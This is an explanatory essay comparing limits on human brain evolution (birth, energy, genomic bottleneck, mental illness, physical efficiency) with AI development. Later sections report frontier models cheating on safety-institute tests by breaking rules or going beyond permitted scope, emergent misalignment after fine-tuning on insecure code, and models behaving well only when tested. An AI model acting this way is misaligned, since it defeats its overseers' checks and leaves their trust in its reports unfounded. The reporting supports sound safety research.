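Labour is still obstructed in 3 to 6 percent of births worldwide, which is puzzling if a wider birth canal would save lives. Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation in *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans*. As newborns get larger relative to the birth canal, fitness rises gradually, because larger newborns survive better and narrower canals give more support. But once the newborn is too large to fit, fitness falls to zero without surgery.

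Babies and pelvises vary, so D follows a bell curve. Suppose that the average birth lies m standard deviations below the edge, and that each standard deviation closer to the edge adds β to fitness, where fitness at the edge is 1. Moving the whole curve slightly closer benefits every baby that fits but pushes a few more over. The gain and the loss balance when

φ(m) = β × Φ(m)

where Φ(m) is the share of babies that fit and φ(m) is the height of the bell curve at the edge. If β is 0.1, m is about 1.7 and 4.5 percent of babies do not fit. Halving β lowers that to about 2 percent. So even weak selection for larger newborns or narrower canals is enough to keep childbirth dangerous.

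Caesarean sections remove the cliff, and Mitteroecker and colleagues predicted that their regular use has already made mismatches 10 to 20 percent more common. For example, a rate of 3 percent of births would have risen to between 3.3 and 3.6 percent. According to *New Publication* (2026), a notice from KLI, the research institute that Mitteroecker heads, a comparison of Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 with French births from 2011 to 2013 supports the model. But diets also improved greatly over the same period, and better-fed mothers have larger babies, so evolution may have contributed little to the change.

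### Did birth stop brains from growing?

The cliff edge limits the size of a newborn's head, but more than 70 percent of brain growth happens after birth. A lineage could therefore evolve larger adult brains without larger newborns if the brain grew faster or for longer in childhood.

Hominins seem to have relied on brain growth after birth for a long time. *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation* compares reconstructed *Australopithecus* pelvises with those of 131 modern mothers whose delivery outcomes are known. It infers that newborns' heads already fit tightly through the pelvis, and that newborns were already helpless, when adult brains were about a third of their present size. If that is right, adult brain size tripled after childbirth had already become difficult. The inference rests on six reconstructions and on assumptions about the size of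 newborns' heads, but it is plausible, since difficult birth is common among placental mammals, as *Humans are not unique* reports.

The pelvis can adapt too. Xu and colleagues found that genes for a wider head tend to go with genes for a wider birth canal (a genetic correlation of 0.22), which reduces mismatches between head and birth canal. They found no link between the shape of a woman's pelvis and the length of her pregnancies, so there is little sign that narrow hips lead to earlier births.

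Difficult birth therefore made larger brains riskier but did not rule them out. This limit is specific to biology. A developer can make a model ten times as large without fitting it through an opening of fixed size or putting an earlier model at risk.

### Feeding a brain before it can pay

Postponing brain growth until after birth means somebody has to feed the child. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues combined brain scans from people of different ages and found that the brain's share of resting energy use peaks at around age five, when the body is growing especially slowly. Between infancy and puberty, body growth slowed as the brain's glucose use rose, and sped up again as glucose use fell. This suggests the brain takes energy that would otherwise go into body growth, although the correlation alone cannot prove it.

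*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives different, older figures for the brain's share: 87 percent in newborns and 44 percent at age five. The later peak is more plausible, because the brain's glucose use changes with age. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that use per gram climbs to twice the adult level at three to four years and stays there until about nine, and that the brain's total daily use is highest at four or five.

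If the brain accounts for 66 percent of a five-year-old's resting energy use, doubling the brain's needs would raise the total by 66 percent, unless the body grew even more slowly. For an adult, the increase would be about 20 percent. A larger brain would therefore raise energy needs by the greatest proportion at an age when children cannot feed themselves.

van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, call this the bootstrapping problem. A growing brain is expensive, yet it brings in little food until its owner has learned to use it, and young animals are also smaller, less experienced and easier for adults to push aside. An animal that had to pay for its own brain growth would run short of energy for years. Parents can solve the problem by supplying the food.

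Birds provide some of the best evidence. Species that feed their chicks in the nest have larger adult brains for their body size than species whose chicks find their own food from the start. Across vertebrates, brain growth also slows sharply at about the time the young become independent. Van Schaik and colleagues add that birds and mammals have brains roughly ten times as large as those of fish, amphibians and reptiles, which mostly leave their eggs unattended. That comparison is less persuasive, because warm-blooded animals differ from cold-blooded ones in many ways besides parental care. None of these comparisons shows whether better care allowed larger brains or larger brains led to better care.

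The need for care might even have favoured intelligence. In a 2016 model by Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd, helpless infants need clever parents, clever parents need large brains, and large brains require earlier and more helpless births, so each change encourages the next. Nelson (2016), in *The Obstetrical Dilemma*, objects that in this model a population starting with a brain the size of *Sahelanthropus*'s and a pregnancy of about 34 weeks is about as likely to evolve towards small brains and long pregnancies as towards large brains and short ones. The model shows that runaway growth is possible, but does not explain why it began in hominins.

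AI developers also have a bootstrapping problem. They must pay for chips, electricity and staff long before a new model brings in any revenue, and a company that runs out of money halfway through training has little to sell. The limit on AI differs from the one on brains because a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its hardware allows, while a band of hominins had to raise every child from birth.

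### Would a larger brain take longer to train?

A larger brain might also need more time to learn. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, bases this idea on a scaling law, a measured formula linking an AI model's performance to its size, training data and compute. For fully trained models, the compute C grows with the square of the number of parameters N:

C ∝ N²

Gros supposes that an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train. A brain twice as large would then need 2² = 4 times as long, or 60 years. It would eventually perform better, but Gros adds that performance in machine learning stays fairly flat for most of training and rises late. A person with the larger brain might therefore lag behind everyone else for the first 40 or 50 years. Few hominins could have waited that long to have children, so natural selection would have eliminated the larger brain. Gros presents this as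 a hypothesis and accepts that energy costs or other constraints may have limited brain size instead.

The step from four times the compute to four times the years is a mistake. Gros defines C as the total resources used in training, which include chips as well as time. A brain with twice as many neurons has about twice as much hardware at work in every year of childhood, so

years of training = C ÷ compute per year ∝ N² ÷ N = N

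and the doubled brain needs 30 years. Counting data gives the same answer. Compute grows with N² because a model twice as large uses twice as much data and does twice as much calculation on each piece of it. At a constant rate of experience, twice the data takes twice as long to collect.

Thirty years would still be a severe handicap, but a comparison with chimpanzees casts doubt on even the corrected figure. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. If humans take 15 years to mature, chimpanzees should take less than two years by Gros's reasoning and about five by the corrected version. They take more than ten. The comparison is rough because bodies also need time to grow, but humans clearly do not take three times as long as chimpanzees to mature.

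Nor does the law imply that a larger network has to train for longer before it catches up with a smaller one. It describes the best way to divide a budget between size and data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the results of training many language models with a formula of the form

error = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ T^b

where T is the amount of training data and the other letters stand for positive constants. With T held fixed, a larger N always gives a smaller error. Applied to people, the formula would put the doubled brain slightly ahead at age 15. Language models also tend to improve fastest at the beginning of training, although some particular skills appear late. Longer childhoods probably did add to the cost of larger brains, because people had more to learn, but Gros's argument gives no good reason to think that learning time alone stopped their growth.

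### Is the brain too large for a lifetime of data?

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues from the same scaling results that the human brain is already too large for the amount of data a person takes in during a lifetime. If so, extra neurons would have too little to learn from, and the cognitive return on a larger brain would have fallen even if food and birth had not limited its size.

Testing this requires converting synapses into parameters and experience into tokens. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, the brain would need 2 × 10^15 tokens at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 110 million by the age of 15, which is too few by a factor of 18 million. But children also learn by looking. By one well-known estimate, a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 3 × 10^15 bits over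 15 years of waking life. If each bit counts as a token, the brain has about as much data as it needs.

Nobody knows which conversion is right, or whether any single number would be adequate. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, and the formula for language models may not apply to how brains learn. The argument is therefore too uncertain to show that human brains are oversized.

Even if brains are too large for the data they learn from, more neurons could still help. In Hoffmann's formula, a model that is too large for its data still improves as it grows, though less than it would with more data. An AI developer divides one compute budget between size and data, but evolution involved a different tradeoff. More neurons require more food, while more years of learning increase the risk that a child dies before reproducing. When childhood is dangerous, selection may favor a large brain that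 learns more from each experience over a small one that needs longer to learn.

Cannell also points to elephants and whales. These animals have large bodies, ample food for their brains' needs, and room for much bigger heads at birth, yet their neuron counts levelled off within a factor of a few of ours. At the 6 kcal per billion neurons a day that Herculano-Houzel found in smaller mammals, a trillion neurons would use 6,000 kcal a day, a tiny fraction of what a blue whale eats. Cannell infers that more neurons would have brought no advantage, perhaps because of signal delays, or because one body can take in and act on only so much information.

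The similarity weakens in the cortex, the part of the brain most involved in thinking, where these lineages did not settle on a common number of neurons. In 2014 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. But about 98 percent of them were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in humans. Estimates for whales vary widely, and one count put the pilot whale's cortex at about 37 billion, more than twice the human number.

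A levelling off would also be hard to interpret, because the fitness benefit of more intelligence may have fallen. A whale has no hands for making tools and cannot light a fire, so being cleverer may do little to help it raise more calves. Elephants and whales are evidence against the idea that food and birth explain the size of every large brain, but they do not show that intelligence itself had become hard to add.

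If Cannell is right about data, AI developers face the same kind of limit at a very different scale. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, over 100,000 times the number of words in the example above. Language models need far more text than children to learn a language, but developers can supply more than a child could take in during one lifetime. The supply of human writing is finite, which is one reason developers also train models on computer-generated text and on problems with checkable answers.

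### What a genome can pass on

Every child has to start learning from the beginning, partly because genes hold so little information. Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, summarise an argument by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and others. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, the units of DNA. Each is one of four kinds and so can store two bits, which gives the genome a capacity of 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where each of 100 trillion synapses leads would need about 3.6 × 10^15 bits, more than half a million times what the genome can hold.

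The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, which then adjusts its own connections through experience. This restriction is called the genomic bottleneck. It may help, since compact rules that work in many circumstances are likely to produce brains that can adapt. But the learned connections disappear when the animal dies. A hominin who spent thirty years learning to track animals could pass on genes that made learning easier, but could pass on the skill itself only by teaching it.

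Teaching, language and, later, writing let people get around part of the bottleneck. Khan and Venkatesan describe libraries and digital archives as extensions of human memory. These collections preserve what somebody managed to put into words, but each reader still has to spend years learning it.

### Copying what a model has learned

A computer can make exact copies of a trained model's parameters, or weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending a copy over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, and the copy can do everything the original can. Every new surgeon has to grow up and go through medical training, but a single training run is enough to produce a thousand copies of a model, given enough chips to run them.

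Copies can also pool what they learn. With the training method DiLoCo, for example, each site's copy benefits from the data at every other site. Developers often cannot transfer weights into a model with a different design, but they can train the new model on text that the old one wrote. This resembles teaching, except that the old model can produce billions of words and the new one can train on them in weeks.

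The genomic bottleneck is thus specific to biology. AI research is quite unlike hominin evolution without it, because a useful skill that one system acquires can become the starting point for all its successors. But most new designs still need a long training run, so developers have to wait to find out whether a new method works at full scale.

Longer training usually gives a better model, but a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may overtake one that committed to its own earlier. Epoch AI concluded in 2022 that training runs of more than about 14 or 15 months would be overtaken by runs that started later.

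The reasoning fits in a line of algebra. Suppose that a model has to be ready by a fixed date, that a run keeps the methods and chips it started with, and that these improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L has to start L before the deadline, so the useful work it does is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. More recent rates shorten the result. If chips get 40 percent more efficient each year and better software halves the compute needed every eight months, then g is about 1.4 per year, and the best length for a developer with a fixed power supply is about nine months. Shorter runs lose surprisingly little. A run of half the best length still does 82 percent as much useful work by the deadline.

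Methods don't have to stay fixed during a run, as assumed. Developers can change some of them partway through, which makes longer runs more attractive. They can also improve an existing model with additional training that takes days or weeks. Nine months is therefore only a rough guide to when it is worth starting again from scratch.

Learning time also limits AI, though in a different way, and the algebra suggests that it would slow recursive self-improvement only a little. If AI systems doubled the rate at which software improves, the best length for a training run would fall from about nine months to five. Unlike a childhood, a training run can get shorter when progress speeds up, as long as the improvements keep coming and there are enough chips to test them.

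## Is mental illness a cost of human intelligence, and does AI pay a similar one?

A larger brain needs more food, more wiring and a longer childhood even when it works perfectly, and it might also go wrong more often. Several psychiatrists and geneticists have proposed that schizophrenia and autism are side effects of human intelligence, which is the kind of hidden drawback that Algernon's law predicts.

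People with schizophrenia may hear voices, hold false beliefs despite strong evidence against them, or lose motivation and emotional expression. Autism affects social communication from early childhood. Schizophrenia affects about 1 percent of people and autism slightly more, and genes contribute heavily to both. People with schizophrenia have fewer children on average, so it is puzzling that natural selection has not made the illness rarer.

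Mental illness can explain why brains stopped growing only if genetic changes enlarged or refined the human brain, the same changes raised the risk of schizophrenia or autism, and the added risk became large enough to stop further change. The first two conditions could hold without the third. Selection favours a change that does more good than harm, so intelligence could keep increasing even with mental illness as a side effect.

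A weaker claim is that complicated systems have more ways to fail. If a system needs n parts and each fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is 1 percent for ten parts and 9.5 percent for a hundred. This is true even if the changes that add ability are not harmful themselves, though spare parts or repairs can reduce the risk. *Genomic Variation, Evolvability, and the Paradox of Mental Illness* lists several theories that intelligence and mental illness trade off against each other, and describes them as interesting but without empirical support. Some evidence has appeared since, but it is uneven.

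### Language and duplicated genes

The psychiatrist Tim Crow made the best-known proposal linking mental illness to human intelligence in *Schizophrenia as the price that homo sapiens pays for language* (2000). He suggested that a genetic change, probably involving DNA that had moved from the X chromosome to the Y, let the two halves of the brain develop asymmetrically. In his view, this asymmetry made language possible, and variation in it left some people prone to schizophrenia. Crow expected to find one gene with a large effect. Geneticists have instead found hundreds of places in the genome that each change the risk slightly.

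Sikela and Searles Quick (2018), in *Genomic trade-offs*, argue that standard genetic studies missed an important sequence, called Olduvai, because it is repetitive. It codes for part of a protein. Humans have about 300 copies, great apes 90 to 130, and non-primate mammals at most nine. Among primates, species with more copies have larger brains.

About 250 of the human copies lie in one region of chromosome 1. When the body makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes line up and exchange segments. Chromosomes with many near-identical sequences can line up wrongly, so one gains copies and the other loses them. If extra copies helped brains grow, selection would have kept this unstable region, and some children in every generation would inherit harmful duplications or deletions.

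Duplications in the region are more common in people with autism and tend to go with large heads, while deletions are more common in people with schizophrenia and tend to go with small heads. But both usually affect many other genes, and they account for only a small fraction of cases. Among autistic people, those with more copies of one Olduvai subtype had greater social difficulties, and a second study found the same. Yet autistic people do not clearly have more copies than other people. Sikela and Searles Quick reply that their test counts copies across the whole genome and cannot show which ones have changed. They may be right, but the most direct prediction of their theory remains unconfirmed. The comparison between primates is also weak support, because any sequence that multiplied mainly in the human lineage would correlate with brain size.

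### Signs of recent selection

In *Genetic Markers of Human Evolution Are Enriched in Schizophrenia* (2016), Srinivasan and colleagues searched the whole genome for a link between schizophrenia and human evolution. They used a score based on comparison with the Neanderthal genome to identify regions where a favourable variant probably spread in humans after the two lineages separated. Variants associated with schizophrenia were more common in those regions than chance would explain (P = 7.3 × 10⁻⁹). They also found 27 candidate locations for schizophrenia genes.

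A very small P value shows that the overlap is unlikely to be chance, but not that the favourable variants caused the added risk. The overlap may also arise because the variants lie in working parts of genes, where schizophrenia variants are common anyway. *Probing the Association between Early Evolutionary Markers and Schizophrenia* tested markers of earlier evolution, including human accelerated regions, which changed little in other mammals but quickly in humans. Schizophrenia variants were more common there too, but mostly because those regions overlap with working parts of genes. *A Systematic Review of the Human Accelerated Regions in Schizophrenia* reports that genome-wide studies have consistently found the excess, but it is unclear how much remains after correcting for the overlap with working parts of genes.

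The dates also make Srinivasan's result a poor explanation for the end of brain growth. Neanderthal brains averaged 1,415 cm³, so a lineage could evolve a very large brain without the variants that spread only in ours. Those variants might still have refined the brain, for example by improving language.

### Fast-evolving neurons and autism

The best evidence for selection comes from Starr and Fraser's *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type* (2025). They measured gene activity in over a million neurons from six species and found that common types of neuron evolve more slowly than rare ones. In one comparison between humans and marmosets, the correlation between how common a type is and how much its gene activity had changed was −0.84. This pattern makes sense if a harmful change does more damage when it affects more cells.

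The most common type of neuron in the cortex, which carries signals between cortical areas, was an exception to this pattern in humans. It had changed much faster in our lineage than in the chimpanzee's. In these cells, genes strongly linked to autism were about four times as likely as other genes to be less active in humans than in chimpanzees.

Diet, age or sample handling could produce such differences, so Starr and Fraser turned to earlier data from small clumps of brain tissue, which researchers had grown from fused human and chimpanzee stem cells. Each cell contained both species' genes in the same surroundings, so any difference in activity between the two versions of a gene had to come from nearby DNA. If these differences had accumulated without selection, the human version should be less active about half the time. But autism-linked genes showed a twofold bias towards lower human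 activity (P = 0.003).

The gene *DLG4*, which is 2.5 times as active in chimpanzees as in humans, is an example of how this could raise the risk of autism. If normal human activity is 1 and autism appears below 0.7 (an invented figure), a mutation that disables one of the gene's two copies lowers a human's activity to 0.5, below the threshold, but a chimpanzee's only to 1.25.

Starr and Fraser had data from only four to seven individuals of each ape species, and the hybrid tissue contained other cells besides the neurons of interest. They also don't know how the lower activity was beneficial. It might have slowed brain development or helped with language. It might also have compensated for a problem that larger brains had caused, such as an imbalance between signals that excite neurons and signals that quieten them. If so, brain growth did have a side effect, which selection then reduced.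 Under any of these explanations, selection kept favoring lower activity despite the risk of autism, which is what we would expect if the risk accompanied the change but didn't stop it.

### Are more intelligent people at greater risk?

If greater intelligence raised the risk of mental illness, highly intelligent people today might have more of it. Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022), in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders*, compared 16,137 people who scored more than two standard deviations above the British average with 236,273 people nearer the average. The high scorers had 31 percent lower odds of general anxiety and 33 percent lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. No mental disorder was significantly more common among them, but they had more allergies and were much more likely to be short-sighted.

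Earlier studies that found an excess often recruited from Mensa, a society for people with high test scores. Parents and teachers often have children tested because of problems at school, so these samples can contain more people with difficulties. Williams and colleagues avoided this bias, but their volunteers were healthier than average and included very few people with schizophrenia or autism, so the study is a weak test of either condition.

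*Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, a study of an entire male population, found that the risk of a diagnosis fell steadily as ability rose, even between brothers. Only affective psychosis, which includes bipolar disorder, lacked a strong link to ability. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* describes two long-term studies in which people with high ability had more bipolar disorder but less schizophrenia, anxiety and depression.

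Genetic variants that raise intelligence test scores tend to lower the risk of schizophrenia, the opposite of a trade-off, and raise the risk of autism a little. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues estimated genetic correlations, which measure how far the same variants influence two traits. In data from 269,867 people, the correlation with intelligence was about −0.2 for schizophrenia and slightly over 0.2 for autism. The link with schizophrenia doesn't seem to come from schooling. *Genetically predicted education attainment in relation to somatic and mental health* found links between genetically predicted intelligence and 11 conditions, and only the one with schizophrenia remained after adjustment for education. In the ancient DNA that Akbari and colleagues studied, the genetic score for schizophrenia also fell as the score for test performance rose.

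The evolution of human intelligence may still have made everyone more prone to mental illness. If all humans carry a variant that made language possible and psychosis more likely, comparing clever people with average ones cannot reveal it. But whether brains could keep improving depends on how much harm the next change would do, and variation among living people is more relevant to that question. Selection could still raise test scores by favoring variants that lower the risk of schizophrenia.

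### New mutations as a rival explanation

Schizophrenia may persist without any compensating benefit because new mutations keep causing it. Suppose that such mutations add new cases in a fraction u of births, and that people with the illness have a fraction s fewer children than others. The illness stops becoming rarer when

share of people affected = u ÷ s

If 1 percent of people are affected and they have half as many children, u must be 0.5 percent, or one birth in 200. No single gene mutates that often. But if damage to any of a thousand genes could cause the illness, each would need a new harmful mutation in only one birth in 200,000, which is realistic. This is a simplification, because most cases probably reflect many small genetic effects rather than one mutation. Still, selection against the illness works slowly. In *Schizophrenia is the price we pay for minds poised near the edge*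 (2025), Philipp Mitteroecker, who also devised the cliff-edge model of birth, and Giuseppe Merola estimate that without new mutations or a compensating benefit, schizophrenia would take about 180 generations, or roughly 5,000 years, to become half as common.

This explanation fits well with geneticists' findings of many genetic variants with small effects. In 2018 Antonio Pardiñas and colleagues also found that schizophrenia variants tend to lie in regions of the genome where selection has been removing harmful mutations, and they found little sign that selection has favoured the variants themselves. The mutation explanation is a version of the weaker claim about complexity, because when a brain depends on more genes, mutations in more places can harm it.

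### The cliff-edge model

Nesse (2004), in *Cliff-edged fitness functions and the persistence of schizophrenia*, proposed a mechanism that could stop further improvement. A trait may bring increasing advantages until the system suddenly fails. Nesse gives the example of racehorses, which breeders selected for speed until a bone in the lower leg became long, light and prone to break. Selection for mental abilities may likewise have brought humans so close to the point of failure that a few people develop schizophrenia.

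Suppose, for example, that a mental trait follows a bell curve and that the 1 percent of people beyond the edge develop schizophrenia and have half as many children. For everyone else, each standard deviation closer to the edge raises the expected number of children by 1.3 percent. The table shows how average fitness changes if the whole population shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation.

| Shift | Effect of the trait | People beyond the edge | Effect of the illness | Net effect |
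|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the edge | +0.13% | 1.30% | −0.15% | −0.02% |
| Away from the edge | −0.13% | 0.76% | +0.12% | −0.01% |

Shifting the average in either direction lowers fitness, so selection holds it where it is and 1 percent of people remain ill. Mitteroecker and Merola developed this explanation more fully in *The cliff edge model of the evolution of schizophrenia* (2024). According to KLI's summary, very weak selection for the trait is enough to explain how common schizophrenia is today.

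*Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* tested the idea using genetic variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia. People with more of these variants had more sexual partners but no more children, which the researchers regard as inconsistent with the model. The result is weaker evidence against the model than they suggest, because at the balance point, a variant that moves people towards the edge slightly helps most carriers and badly harms a few, so its average effect on the number of children is close to zero. Even among healthy people, an advantage of 1.3 percent would amount to about 0.03 extra children for someone who would otherwise have two. The result therefore doesn't rule out the model, but this is largely because the effects the model predicts are so hard to distinguish from no effect.

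Nobody has identified the trait that supposedly has a cliff edge in fitness, and Nesse has since put this explanation of schizophrenia on hold partly for that reason. Brain size is a poor candidate because people with schizophrenia have slightly smaller brains on average. It fits autism better, since some studies have found unusually fast early brain growth in autistic children.

Mental illness would also have to reduce fitness a lot to limit brain size. Suppose an extra 100 cm³ of brain doubled the rate of schizophrenia from 1 to 2 percent. If people with schizophrenia had half as many children as others, average fitness would fall by only 0.5 percent, and the larger brain would still spread if it improved survival or fertility by more than that. Some human abilities may well come with a higher risk of mental illness, particularly autism, but there is no good evidence that this risk stopped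 brains from growing.

### Do AI failures grow with capability?

AI systems do not have schizophrenia or autism, and their faults have different causes. The analogy is that in both brains and AI systems, a change that adds ability may also add faults. For AI, researchers can at least measure whether failures become more common as systems improve.

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that greater intelligence might make behaviour less consistent, since humans are apparently the cleverest animals and are often a "hot mess". Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this on language models. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

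error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time, while variance comes from giving different answers on different attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. On science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, models that reasoned for longer or took more actions had higher error-incoherence. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

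The blog post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for the correlation between longer reasoning and less consistent answers. A long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one, so the correlation might come from the questions rather than the models. The correlation is real either way, but it does not show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent.

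The results for model size were mixed. In a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Larger models also made fewer errors overall. Error-incoherence can rise even when total error falls, because it is the proportion of error that comes from variance. For example, if a small model has a bias² of 30 and a variance of 10, and a large model has a bias² of 2 and a variance of 6, the large model has less of both, but its error-incoherence is 75 percent, compared with 25 percent for the small model.

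*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another blog post, makes the same criticism and argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. A reply from the research team accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The study therefore doesn't provide evidence that more capable models fail more often at a given task.

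More reliable AI systems may still fail as often in practice, because people give them longer tasks. A system that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake. A system that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step has the same chance of completing ten thousand.

Deliberate cheating is a different kind of failure that could undermine recursive self-improvement. An AI researcher that cheats on an experiment may report an improvement that does not exist, and later systems would build on it. Britain's AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model breaks explicit rules or goes outside the permitted scope of a test. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all the leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks did so. OpenAI's GPT-5.6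 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. Since both models evidently understood the rules, cheating may depend more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is.

Even if better training made cheating rarer, the total harm might not fall. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. If models cheated one-fifth as often but each incident did ten times as much harm, expected harm would double. AISI also treats its results as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

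### Side effects of training

Training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others, which more closely resembles a genetic side effect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause.

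Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. In a follow-up, Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training a model with only half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, so it does not require a highly capable model. Researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. A hominin population had no comparably quick way to reverse a harmful side effect.

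Good behaviour can spread to other tasks too, though this depends on the training method. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have wrongly believed the problem was solved.

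### The time it takes to check a successor

These side effects give a self-improving system a reason to slow down. A system with a goal will usually achieve less of it if its successor pursues a different one. Copying a model's weights preserves whatever goals it has, but training a better model may not. Such a system therefore has reason to check its successor before handing over the work, and so does a company that has to answer for how its models behave.

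Suppose that designing a successor takes eight months and that each generation halves the time, to four months, two months, one month and so on. Without checks, the series would finish within 16 months. If each successor also needs two months of checks, the rounds take ten, six, four and three months, and no later round can take less than two. The acceleration therefore ends unless the checks also get faster.

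Checks on a self-improving AI may also have to become more thorough. If each round of self-improvement carries a 1 percent chance of an undetected change in goals, the chance of at least one over 50 rounds is about 40 percent. Keeping the total risk at 1 percent would require a risk of about 0.02 percent per round. A developer racing competitors might accept the higher risk, in which case unreliability would make self-improvement more dangerous without slowing it.

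Mistakes do much less harm to a developer than to a species. Natural selection can only act on variants in living animals, while a developer can test a model before anyone relies on it and return to the previous version if the new one is worse. A developer can also ask a model the same question many times and combine the answers. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E answers reduced variance in proportion to 1/E but left bias unchanged, so repetition helps with inconsistency but not with a goal that is consistently wrong.

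Reverting to an earlier version of an AI system works only if someone notices the fault in time. A payment, a deleted database or a leaked file may be impossible to undo, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave well until the test ends. AI systems can do much of the checking, but systems that cheat on their own work may be unreliable at checking their successors.

The genetic side effects that may link human intelligence to mental illness are specific to biology. AI development, like evolution, has to keep a complicated system working while changing it, but developers can find and reverse many faults before they do harm. For recursive self-improvement, the main drawback is the time that careful checking takes, which could be substantial if the checks still depend on people after the rest of the research no longer does.

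## Is the brain already close to the best design that physics allows?

Developers can test, repair and copy AI systems in ways that evolution could not, but AI systems and brains face the same physical limits. If natural selection has already brought the brain close to those limits, a self-improving system could not get far beyond it through better design alone, and would have to add more chips and power. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that if brains fall short of the practical limits on energy efficiency by a factor of a million, computer hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching them, and an intelligence explosion might compress those decades into a much shorter time. If brains are already near the limits, he argues, matching them would use up most of the improvement available.

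### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. The minimum heat for erasing one bit (a single zero or one) is the Landauer limit:

minimum energy per bit = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the limit is 3 × 10^−21 joules. Such a small amount of heat is hard to detect, and physicists first measured it in 2012. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes how they trapped a tiny bead with a laser and tracked it as it flipped between two positions.

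The brain runs on roughly 20 watts. If signals cross its synapses 10^15 times a second, each crossing uses

20 ÷ 10^15 = 2 × 10^−14 joules

which is about seven million times the Landauer limit. But the number of crossings is uncertain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, discusses a range of 10^13 to 10^15 a second in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, and prefers the lower part of it, up to 10^14.

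| Synaptic events per second | Joules per event | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 × 10^−12 | 670 million |
| 10^14 | 2 × 10^−13 | 67 million |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^−14 | 7 million |

The table counts each event as one erased bit. If a synaptic event does work that would take a computer a thousand erasures, the table's multiples are a thousand times too high. In a passage quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Yudkowsky estimates that the brain falls short of the physical limit by a factor of about half a million. He attributes the gap to the thousands of ions that neurons must pump after each spike.

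Expert opinions seem to conflict. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert presumes that selection has highly optimised the brain's energy efficiency, because the brain uses so much energy. Both can be right if the best brain that selection could build from cells is still very far from the Landauer limit.

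### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell thinks that the bare limit is a misleading standard because a computer also has to be reliable. Heat jostles every component, and a bit that rests on an energy barrier E flips by accident with a probability of about

e^(−E/kT)

An energy barrier of kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, fails half the time, so the bit it protects holds no information. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10^−20 joules) still fails about 2 percent of the time. A barrier of 1 electronvolt, more than 50 times the Landauer limit, fails less than once in 10^16 attempts.

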